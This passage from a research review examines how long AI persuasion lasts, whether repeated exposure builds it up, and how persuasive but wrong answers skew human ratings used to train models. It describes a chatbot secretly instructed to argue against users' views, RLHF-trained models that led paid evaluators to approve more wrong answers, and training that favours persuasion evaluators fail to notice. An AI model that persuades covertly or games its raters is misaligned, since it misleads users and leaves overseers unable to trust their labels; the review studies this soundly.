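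Lin and colleagues found larger effects where opinions were probably less settled. In their Canadian experiment, the share of people intending to vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher among those who heard the case for him than among those who heard the case for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The immediate effect varies several-fold between topics. The two estimates of how much of it remains after one month are similar, at about a third and about 39%.

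### Studies that found more persistence

Four smaller studies appear to show AI influence fading less than this, but most of them measured it sooner or measured something other than an opinion on an issue.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could change how people reason about right and wrong. The researchers built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. Each participant discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged each dilemma right after discussing it. Two weeks later, participants judged all 20 again alone. The researchers estimated from the pattern of answers how strongly each person leaned toward rules and toward consequences.

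The final sample included 124 of the 160 people recruited. The gap between the two groups on rule-based reasoning was 0.90 standard deviations at first and 0.53 two weeks later. On reasoning from consequences, it was 0.98 and then 0.73. The group sizes imply wide 95% intervals for the later figures, roughly 0.17 to 0.89 and 0.37 to 1.09. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, but the gaps shrank to 59% and 74% of their initial size, a substantial loss for two weeks. The experiment also had no untreated group. Because the two chatbots pushed in different directions, the gap between the groups combines their effects, and we can't tell much about the size of either one.

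*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports an effect that had not faded after 14 days. In a randomized experiment with 400 people, a model taught half of them about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, and asked questions that led them to apply the idea to their own lives. Compared with an unrelated conversation of the same length, this raised humility by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.100 to 0.273). After 14 days the effect was again 0.187 (interval 0.096 to 0.279).

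The estimates suggest that the effect lasted in full, but the experiment can't exclude the loss of almost half of it, because the interval for the difference between the two measurements runs from −0.092 to 0.091. The experiment also used a reflective exercise in which the participants did much of the work and nobody argued for a position. A rater who became humbler about her own beliefs might check an impressive answer more carefully, or she might defer to it.

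In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had a chatbot steer 811 Americans toward the middle position on aid to Ukraine. The average distance from the middle of a seven-point scale fell by 0.39 points relative to a control chatbot, with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.52. Most people didn't move. In the treated group, 33% came closer to the middle, compared with 9% of the control group.

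Walter's follow-up is the most carefully disguised of the group. About 29 days later, he surveyed 70% of the participants under a different researcher's name, with a new layout and extra questions, so that they would not connect it with the chatbot. The effect was still statistically significant, so participants had probably not just been telling the researcher what he wanted to hear. But the result could be significant whether a third of the effect remained or nearly all of it.

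The fourth study followed people for the longest and is the most useful for seeing how the effect fades. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. The initial sample was 632 people, of whom 499 answered after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen. Compared with a control group that wrote a short paragraph about its own views, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations immediately, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen.

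Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Given the group sizes, the interval for each of the last two is roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the effect may have vanished by week seven or may have hardly shrunk. Sheen concludes that attitudes had changed durably, because people who had talked to the chatbot were still 0.32 points more favorable on a nine-point scale after eighteen weeks than at the start, while the control group showed no significant change. But the proper test of the chatbot's effect is the comparison between the groups, which doesn't establish whether the effect lasted.

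### The shape of the decay

A constant rate of fading, the simplest assumption and the one behind any single half-life, does not fit the measurements. If 39% of an effect remains after a month, the half-life is about 22 days. The share left after ten months would be 0.39 to the tenth power, which is under 0.01%. A 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points in 2026. Even the bottom of their interval, 0.4 points, is hundreds of times larger than a constant rate predicts. The spread in their follow-up dates does not explain the gap, because a constant rate would leave less than 1% after five months.

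Working backward gives the same mismatch. An effect that faded at a constant rate to 14% of its original size over ten months would have to keep about 82% of its size each month, twice the share that the 2025 experiments found remained after the first month.

A curve with two parts fits better. Suppose that a share a of the effect lasts and the rest fades with half-life h. Retention after t days is then

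R(t) = a + (1 − a) · 2^(−t/h)

Setting a to 0.14 and requiring 39% after 30 days gives h of about 17 days. The table compares both curves with the measurements.

| Time since conversation | Study | Measured retention | Constant rate | Fast loss and lasting remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Sheen | 62% | 80% | 78% |
| 2 weeks | Lyu and colleagues | 59% and 74% | 64% | 62% |
| 1 month | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 36–42% | 39% | 39% |
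| 1 month | Lin and colleagues | about a third | 39% | 39% |
| 7 weeks | Sheen | 33% | 21% | 25% |
| 18 weeks | Sheen | 31% | 2% | 14% |
| 10 months (median) | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14% | under 0.01% | 14% |

The one-month and ten-month figures determine the two-part curve, so only the other rows test it. The two curves are almost the same for the first month. After that they separate, and the measurements stay well above the constant-rate curve. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies also disappears, since retention of 59–74% after two weeks is about what one would expect if it falls to 39% after four.

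The lasting remainder may not be permanent. A curve on which retention after t days equals (1 + t)^(−0.27) also passes through 39% at one month, but it keeps falling, more and more slowly. It gives 57% after a week, 34% after seven weeks and 21% after ten months, and the ten-month figure is within the range that the 2026 follow-up allows. No measurements so far can distinguish a permanent remainder from this slow decline.

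A mixture of people could produce either pattern. If most participants drift back within weeks while a few keep the new opinion, the average effect drops quickly and then levels off, even though no individual's opinion follows that curve. Memory may also play a part. In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their minds more, but that remembering the argument accurately made no difference. A person might therefore keep a conclusion after forgetting the figures that led to it.

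These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments in the table used different models, topics, countries and scales. The two Hackenburg studies are the most comparable, since both used British participants and 100-point scales. But the 2025 retention figures come from GPT-4o, while the 2026 study used several newer models and far fewer issues. A single experiment that measured the same people's views after a week, a month, three months and a year, with enough participants left at the end, would be better evidence than the whole table.

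### What this means for a label

The optimist is largely right about standing attitudes. Someone whom a model persuaded once, and who then had nothing more to do with the subject, would return most of the way to her earlier opinion within three months. If she served as an auditor after ten months, little of the original influence would be left to distort her judgment. But these were mostly isolated conversations. People who use a chatbot every day are in a different position, and an eight-week experiment on repeated use provides more direct evidence about them.

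Recovery also takes longer than a seven-day half-life would imply. In the rent example, the better answer leads by 1 and persuasion initially adds 1.5 to the worse one. If the effect on verdicts faded along the two-part curve, a rater would be more likely than not to choose the worse answer for about 12 days, compared with four days under a seven-day half-life. After 28 days she would still choose it 41% of the time, against 27% without persuasion. A developer who waited a week or two before asking her again would gain fairly little, unless someone had corrected the false claims in the meantime.

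Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 12.9 points straight after the conversation, of which 1.9 points remained months later. The 12.9-point figure is the closest to a rater's situation, because developers usually collect ratings without waiting.

Neither number can go into the formula for a wrong label, because a shift of 12.9 points in agreement with a policy can't be converted into a percentage of wrong labels. The participants gave their own views on public questions, many of which have no correct answer, and didn't compare a sound answer with an unsound one. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons. The models were also instructed to persuade, whereas a model in training is usually just answering a question.

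Dropout adds some doubt about how long the persuasion lasted, though none about the immediate effects. Where the studies give numbers, 13% to 45% of participants missed the final follow-up. Walter found nearly the same immediate effect in the people who came back as in the full sample, which suggests they hadn't been easier to persuade in the first place. But this can't show whether the people who dropped out kept their new opinions for as long. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* also worried that people willing to continue a conversation with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments.

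Participants' ratings of their conversation partner are the closest thing to a training label in these experiments, and the more persuasive partner doesn't always get the higher rating. In the donation study, the AI raised more money than the canvassers, and people rated it higher for the strength of its arguments and for how much it had taught them. In Walter's experiment, the persuasive chatbot told people more that they didn't know, but they enjoyed it less, trusted it less and felt that it addressed their concerns less well than a control chatbot instructed to validate whatever they already believed. Training on those ratings would have favored the chatbot that agreed with people over the one that changed their minds.

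## Field experiments: whether repeated exposure makes up for fading

Most people in the survey experiments talked to a persuasive AI only once, and much of the effect later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% of it left after five to ten months. Claim (b) is about people who see more persuasive output before the effect of earlier output has worn off. Testing it requires an experiment that exposes the same people repeatedly over days or weeks.

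### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday chatbot use. The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks the chatbot behaved normally so that people could get used to it, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for eight weeks.

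In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could do so only when a conversation already touched on a related topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The control group used the same chatbot without the instruction. The third group did too until the final survey, when its members had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers paid all participants to hold at least ten conversations a week on topics they chose themselves.

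Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions toward the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41). On a five-point scale, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points. When Velez and colleagues treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot, the stealth persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

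The effect was small mainly because the chatbot rarely argued its assigned side. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Users the chatbot was meant to persuade to support basic income averaged 3.0 such conversations, and those it was meant to persuade to oppose it averaged 1.8. Users averaged 1.2 conversations in eight weeks in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

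The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain why the stealth effect was smaller. When the researchers adjusted for people who never had one, the estimate rose only to 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Stealth conversations also contained less about basic income, with a median of 54 words in sentences on the topic, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing favored the open conversation too, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while some of the stealth mentions were weeks old by the final survey.

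### Looking for accumulation

If the mentions had a cumulative effect, it should have grown over the eight weeks. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth. Their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from zero.

People with more exposure weren't persuaded more either. Velez and colleagues replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. In the stealth group, the third of people with the most predicted opportunities later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But an increase of one standard deviation in predicted exposure changed the effect by only −0.003 (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

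These tests would have detected strong accumulation but could easily have missed weak accumulation. If effects simply added up and never faded, an effect of 0.034 from 1.2 conversations would be about 0.03 per conversation. The top third had about one more conversation than the bottom third, so it should have moved about 0.03 further. The interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.08, which is consistent with both simple addition and no accumulation. The re-exposure formula also predicts very little build-up when exposures are weeks apart, so a null result here doesn't count against the formula.

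The more robust finding is that the stealth effect after eight weeks, even at the top of its interval, was a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Someone who encounters a persuasive sentence or two every few weeks ends up far less persuaded than someone who has just spent several minutes on the subject.

A later analysis suggests that recent exposure mattered more than total exposure. The effect was 0.122 standard deviations among people who had an opening for basic income on the day they took the final survey, 0.099 among those who had one in the last 24 hours, 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days, and 0.034 among everyone. This pattern is consistent with each mention having a modest effect that soon wore off. But Velez and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing their results, and they warn against reading it as causal. People who discuss money with a chatbot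 the day before a survey may differ from others, including in how open they are to the argument. An opening also only means that the user wrote something that could have prompted a mention of basic income, and in most cases the chatbot didn't mention it.

The experiment can't show how long the stealth effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

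### The same chatbot after it stopped arguing

A side experiment on the same service provides better evidence about fading. Before the basic income study began, the researchers gave half of the 4,423 enrolled users a chatbot that argued social media is good for mental health, and gave the other half a chatbot that presented both sides. They paid participants to discuss the subject, so exposure was far more reliable than in the main experiment. The persuasive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations immediately and by 0.101 three weeks later. Between five and eight weeks after the first measurement, the effect was 0.06 to 0.08. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the chatbot stopped arguing, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

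That is 60% of the effect after three weeks and 16% after nine. The two-part curve fitted to the survey experiments would give about 50% and 21%, which is close given that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. The researchers hadn't preregistered this experiment.

It is useful for claim (b) because these people kept using the same chatbot throughout. They were familiar with it and held several conversations a week, but its influence on this subject still faded once it stopped arguing for its position. Regular use of a chatbot therefore isn't re-exposure in itself. Something has to renew the particular influence, by repeating either the position or a style that makes weak answers look good.

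### How a rater's exposure differs

A user of this service could skim a reply, and the persuasive argument was an aside in a conversation about something else. A paid rater reads every output closely because she has to judge it, and the persuasive part may be the whole answer. She may also read hundreds of outputs a week, while the average member of the stealth group saw a persuasive argument about once in seven weeks. The experiment is evidence against a large buildup of persuasion from infrequent exposure, but it did not test frequent exposure like hers.

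How often a rater is exposed to the same influence depends on what the model repeats. On the researchers' service, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. If a rater's work had the same mix and she read 500 outputs a week, she would see about nine on economic problems each week but only one on abortion every five weeks. Her views on abortion would have plenty of time to recover between exposures. However, answers on any subject can include a dozen precise figures, so she could see answer B's style every few minutes. If frequent exposure distorts labels, it seems more likely to do so by changing what raters think a good answer looks like than by changing their opinions on particular policies.

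### Whether training would favor open persuasion

Re-exposure also depends on whether training makes persuasive output more common. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from users to which the stealth chatbot had replied by mentioning basic income. They generated a new reply to each message under the openly persuasive instruction, then scored both replies with Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. The stealth replies averaged 10.3 and the open replies 7.0, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs.

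The gap came entirely from the 253 pairs in which the open reply brought up basic income, where the stealth reply won 80% of the time. In the other 184 pairs, the two replies scored about the same.

This modestly supports the optimist's view, since training against such a reward model would discourage a chatbot from lecturing people about basic income when they asked about something else. But the open reply may lose points because it changes the subject. Answer B in the rent example is persuasive about what the user asked, so it would avoid that penalty. The comparison also had no third reply without persuasion, so it can't show whether a brief, well-placed argument scores better or worse than none, which determines whether training would spread or remove it.

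Users' reactions fit the same pattern. People who had the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade me" than people who had a neutral chat. The stealth group rated its chatbot only 0.13 higher than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Training on ratings like these would penalize obvious persuasion much more than subtle persuasion. This would reduce the total amount of persuasion but favor the kind that evaluators are least likely to notice.

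### Several exposures in a row

The effects of closely spaced exposures seem to add up in the short run. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) presented biased content to 1,488 undecided American voters on imitations of Google search, Twitter and the Alexa voice assistant. Some participants received three rounds of content with the same slant and stated their voting preference after each. The researchers measured the percentage increase in the number of people inclined to vote for the candidate the content favored.

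| Simulated platform | After one exposure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Twitter | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

*Increase in the number of participants inclined to vote for the favored candidate, from Epstein and colleagues.*

Three exposures had 1.4 to 1.6 times the effect of one, whereas simple addition would have given three times the effect. The rounds followed one another, so the effect had little time to fade. Saturation probably explains the shortfall, at least for Alexa. If about half the participants favored a candidate at the start, a 100% increase means that everyone now does, so nobody is left to persuade. In the search experiment, each later round also reused some of the earlier results, so participants saw less new material.

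These experiments used simulated platforms and had no preregistered plan, and the researchers selected undecided voters because they might be easy to sway. Nobody measured the effects days later, so the experiments also can't show whether repetition outpaces fading. They do suggest that effects can accumulate even when more participants suspect bias. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which six biased answers from a voice assistant shifted more votes than one (65.8% against 43.8%), although the share of participants who suspected bias rose from 4.9% to 40.7%.

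Older research on advertising and speeches gives reasons to expect the gains to end and perhaps reverse. In experiments that the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published in 1979, people who heard the same message several times agreed with it more at first and then less. Cacioppo and Petty proposed that early repetitions let listeners take in the arguments, but that after that, repetition bores or irritates them and they think of objections. *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’*, a field study of posters and similar messages about respiratory viruses, found mixed results. Men's intention to comply was highest after one or two exposures, while women's was higher after more.

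The pattern for factual claims is different. People tend to judge a statement truer when they have seen it before, an effect psychologists call illusory truth. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* summarizes research finding that the first few repetitions add the most, that repetitions work better spaced out than close together, and that the effect survives even when a label marks the statement as uncertain. So a rater who sees the same false rent figure in many answers may tire of the argument and start looking for its flaws, but the figure may also come to seem true because it is familiar.

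Unlike a poster, a language model can also make the same case in new words each time. That should delay the boredom, because the reader always has something new to take in. So the downturn Cacioppo and Petty found may come later for AI output than it did for a repeated speech, or may apply only to recognizable habits of style.

### Conversations over days and weeks

Researchers have also begun to follow people through repeated conversations, though few of the models in these studies were arguing for a position. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic with one model once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in what people wrote, and the interface encouraged people to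 challenge the models in return.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports the results separately. Participants' ratings of how convinced they were of their initial arguments mostly stayed close to their starting levels, but participants more readily reported that a conversation had changed their opinion. The paper interprets this second measure as a feeling of having been influenced, which needn't mean that any belief changed.

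This looks like weak evidence against accumulation. The study had no control group, and a model that criticizes someone's reasoning isn't necessarily pushing her toward a particular conclusion, so there may have been no persuasion to accumulate. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with the format. The gap between the two measures is still relevant to labels, because a rater could find an answer impressive and mark it as better without changing her own view.

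Trust in the chatbot grows more clearly than agreement with it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days, for 15 to 20 minutes each time. Some talked to a model that remembered earlier sessions, some to one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and some to one with no personal information about them. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalization made little difference to these trends, so repeated use is the more likely cause. But the study had no comparison group without an AI, and it didn't measure opinions on any issue.

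*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found a similar pattern in a month-long study in which people discussed dubious news with a model. The share of human messages that agreed with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Some of the increase could be sensible, since people who find a model reliable have reason to agree with it more often.

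Rising trust would distort labels only if it helped one of answers A and B more than the other. This would happen if trust made an evaluator check less, because the answer with more false claims would gain more. In the basic income experiment, people who trusted the chatbot before the arguments began moved 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest. This is only a hint of such an effect, because chance could easily produce a difference that large.

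The best evidence on people who rate a model every day suggests that the appeal of a warm model fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each session. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking for some groups and colder for others. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions and stayed stable.

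Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior in the long run. For claim (b), this means repetition worked against the model, since evaluators were harder to charm in week four than on day one. The finding also complicates the idea that auditors should be people who rarely use the model. Newcomers have no accumulated influence from the model, but a charming style works best on them.

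Attachment didn't fall with the ratings. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people were also drawn to models that readily affirm what they say. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a model as from close friends and family. When offered a choice of styles, most people chose the affirming one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Users like these keep coming back, so their exposure continues, and some of their clicks may become training labels.

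### How far claim (b) holds

Claim (b) looks mostly wrong when exposure is sparse. Occasional arguments in ordinary chatbot use have tiny effects, and familiarity with a chatbot doesn't preserve an opinion once the chatbot stops arguing for it. An auditor who uses the model for her own work on mixed subjects probably has only sparse exposure to arguments about most of her opinions.

It is plausible but unproven that frequent exposure makes up for fading, and the effects probably accumulate much less than simple addition suggests. Under the re-exposure formula with a seven-day half-life, the effect on a daily reader levels off at more than ten times the effect of one exposure. No result in the human data is close to that size. Three exposures in a row gave about one and a half times the effect of one, and in the four-week rating study the appeal of a particular style shrank by more than half.

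Testing whether repeated exposure makes up for fading would take an experiment on evaluators. Some raters would label ordinary answers every day for a month, while others would label a set that included many persuasive but unsound answers. Both groups would judge the same new pairs of answers once during the month and again after a few weeks off. If the second group made more errors in favor of persuasive answers during the month, and the difference shrank after the break, repeated exposure would be offsetting the fading. If the second group instead became better at spotting persuasive but unsound answers, repetition would be helping them correct for persuasion.

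## Experiments on evaluators: errors made while grading, and how many labels must be wrong

To measure how often evaluators give wrong labels, researchers need questions with known answers. A few studies have used such questions to test human evaluators. Others have deliberately corrupted labels to see how much error training can tolerate.

### Wrong answers approved before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, was the first direct test. People graded a model's answers from before and after training on human-preference rewards, without being told which version had written each answer.

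In the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question. Each question came with a passage of several thousand words, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run their own tests on it. Both tasks paid more for correct grades than for wrong ones, and the reading task paid $3 for a correct grade and $1.50 for a wrong one.

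The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated human grades on the same kind of reading question, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, there weren't enough human grades to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The results of those tests agreed with the students' grades almost as closely as the students agreed with one another.

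| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All grades that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

*Figures from Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF. The approval rates for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.*

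The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong answers 50% to 62% more often after training. The models had barely improved at either task, so a developer who tracked only the approval rate would have overestimated their progress.

Claim (a) depends on whether evaluators approved wrong answers more often than correct ones, which can be estimated from the overall error rates. If half the answers are correct, the approval rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones equals 100% minus twice the error rate. That assumption is about right for the reading task. On it, the approval rate was 14 points higher for correct answers before training with the task-specific reward, and 17 points higher for wrong answers afterward. With the general reward, the lead of correct answers shrank from 18 points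 to 4. In the terms of the rent example, persuasion outweighed quality with the task-specific reward and nearly canceled it with the general one.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. It didn't come from laziness either, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

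### Whether ordinary training caused it

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), argue that much of this result may come from bugs in the training setup. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but question whether this experiment shows it happening by accident under normal conditions.

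Chandna and colleagues found in the code that the reward model for the reading task never received the passage, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right. The model in training received only the start of the passage, and GPT-4o judged that nearly nine in ten of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training under those conditions can still teach a model to sound right, but not to answer correctly. In the programming task, the software cut off part of the problem description in roughly a third of cases.

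They then reran the training for the reading task with the general reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. Next they gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too.

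It isn't clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again while keeping the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern was fragile, though missing text alone doesn't explain it. They didn't rerun the other two setups, and nobody graded the repaired model's answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still write wrong answers that convince people.

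The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward model were deliberate. They argued that people with a few minutes can't check a long text either, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic, flawed supervision. They also said that popular training software often shortens texts in this way. They had never told or trained the model to deceive anyone, and they still call the effect unintended, although they concede that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

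The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model in training. Developers have to rely on hurried graders, but they have no reason to train a model on questions about text it can't see. The paper also hadn't mentioned that the model was being trained this way.

Whatever produced the answers, evaluators who were paid to be right approved many more of the wrong ones, so the critique doesn't affect the human grades. It does weaken the inference that ordinary training would produce such answers. The experiment also didn't test how training on the evaluators' mistaken grades would affect another model.

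### Errors with newer models

Several later studies find related errors without relying on that training setup. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for answers to scientific reasoning questions and were sometimes told to defend a false one. The models were very persuasive, and preregistered tests found no advantage for those that argued for the truth.

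That result is bad for label quality, because an evaluator who relied on equally persuasive arguments would choose almost at random. But her labels wouldn't favor false answers, so this isn't quite the error that claim (a) describes.

Feedback helped when participants could learn from an outside source whether the model had been right. Its past record then affected how much it persuaded them, though this adjustment was "far from perfect". Even people who recognized that a model was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. A developer could give raters similar feedback by mixing in questions with known answers and showing them the results afterward.

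*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who, like hurried raters, had no means of checking a model's answer. Some saw the model's reasoning, some a summary of it, and some an explanation written afterward. The reasoning and the later explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When raters compare answers, this effect would favor the one with the most persuasive explanation.

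*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports the error most like the systematic one in the rent example. Over three rounds of grading, evaluators rated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also gave different reasons for the same score, with one grader marking an answer down as out of date and another as incomplete. Their shared preference for references is the more serious problem, because a model can easily add more of them.

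### Choices that evaluators did not recognize

Raters may not notice a wrong label even if they see it again. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the rejected answer and presented it as the person's choice. People raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps (interval 86% to 94%).

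In 34.5% of the swaps, the person didn't object, but their written reason described the answer they had originally chosen. Some trace of the preference had survived in these cases, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preferences were empty. In 21% of the swaps, the reason fitted only the answer the person had rejected. Most of the remaining reasons were too vague to match to either. The page also showed one answer at a time, so people had to compare it with their memory of the other.

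Swapping someone's recorded choice isn't persuasion either, because the answers didn't change the person's verdict. The experiment is more relevant to checking labels than to how wrong labels arise. If a developer showed raters their past labels and asked them to confirm, many would probably approve whatever they saw. Hiding the old label and asking for a fresh judgment would be safer.

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance. This suggests that many of the pairs were close calls, which persuasion reverses most easily.

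Automated graders had a different weakness. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected, and nine of them corrected this almost every time. But when Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

### How many random errors halve the reward margin

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. The study used the reward margin, which is the score of the answer that evaluators chose minus the score of the one they rejected, averaged over many test pairs. If evaluators chose answer A over answer B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the margin for that pair is 1.0. If the scores were 0.7 and 0.6, the margin would be only 0.1. The usual accuracy check would count both cases as correct, because it measures only how often the reward model picks the right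 answer.

Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained reward models on them. After testing the models on unaltered labels, Wu estimated that reversing 16.3% of the training labels halved the margin of a model with 86 million parameters, and that reversing 32.6% halved the margin of a model with two billion.

Accuracy changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. Random reversals bring the scores of good and bad answers closer together but seldom change which is higher.

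In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing about 24% of the labels would halve the learned gap in the rent example, from 1 to 0.5. Wu's two figures fall on either side of that percentage. With the gap halved, the reward model would still favor the sound answer, and a developer could restore the strength of the signal by raising the optimization pressure.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers. The gain in quality shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. But even the reward model trained at 50% gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. A developer therefore can't conclude from rising reward scores that the labels were sound.

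A developer would find errors caused by persuasion even harder to see. Wu's accuracy check relied on clean test labels, but in practice test labels often come from the same raters as the training labels. If answer B sways those raters in both sets, a reward model that learns their mistake will match the test labels, and its measured accuracy may not fall. Wu did find statistical tests that detect 10% corruption, but they require training several reward models or having one known to be clean.

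### Training that tolerates random noise

Research has found that training tolerates even more errors when the rewards come from automatic checks, as they do for mathematics and code. Researchers can add errors to these checks at a known rate and compare the resulting model with one trained on perfect checks.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did this with short programming problems. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and the researchers sometimes reversed the test results for the whole group of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average final score was within one percentage point of the score after clean training. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, since the uncertainty interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points.

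As with careless raters, random reversals weaken the average signal without changing its direction. With 20% of groups reversed, 60% of it is left.

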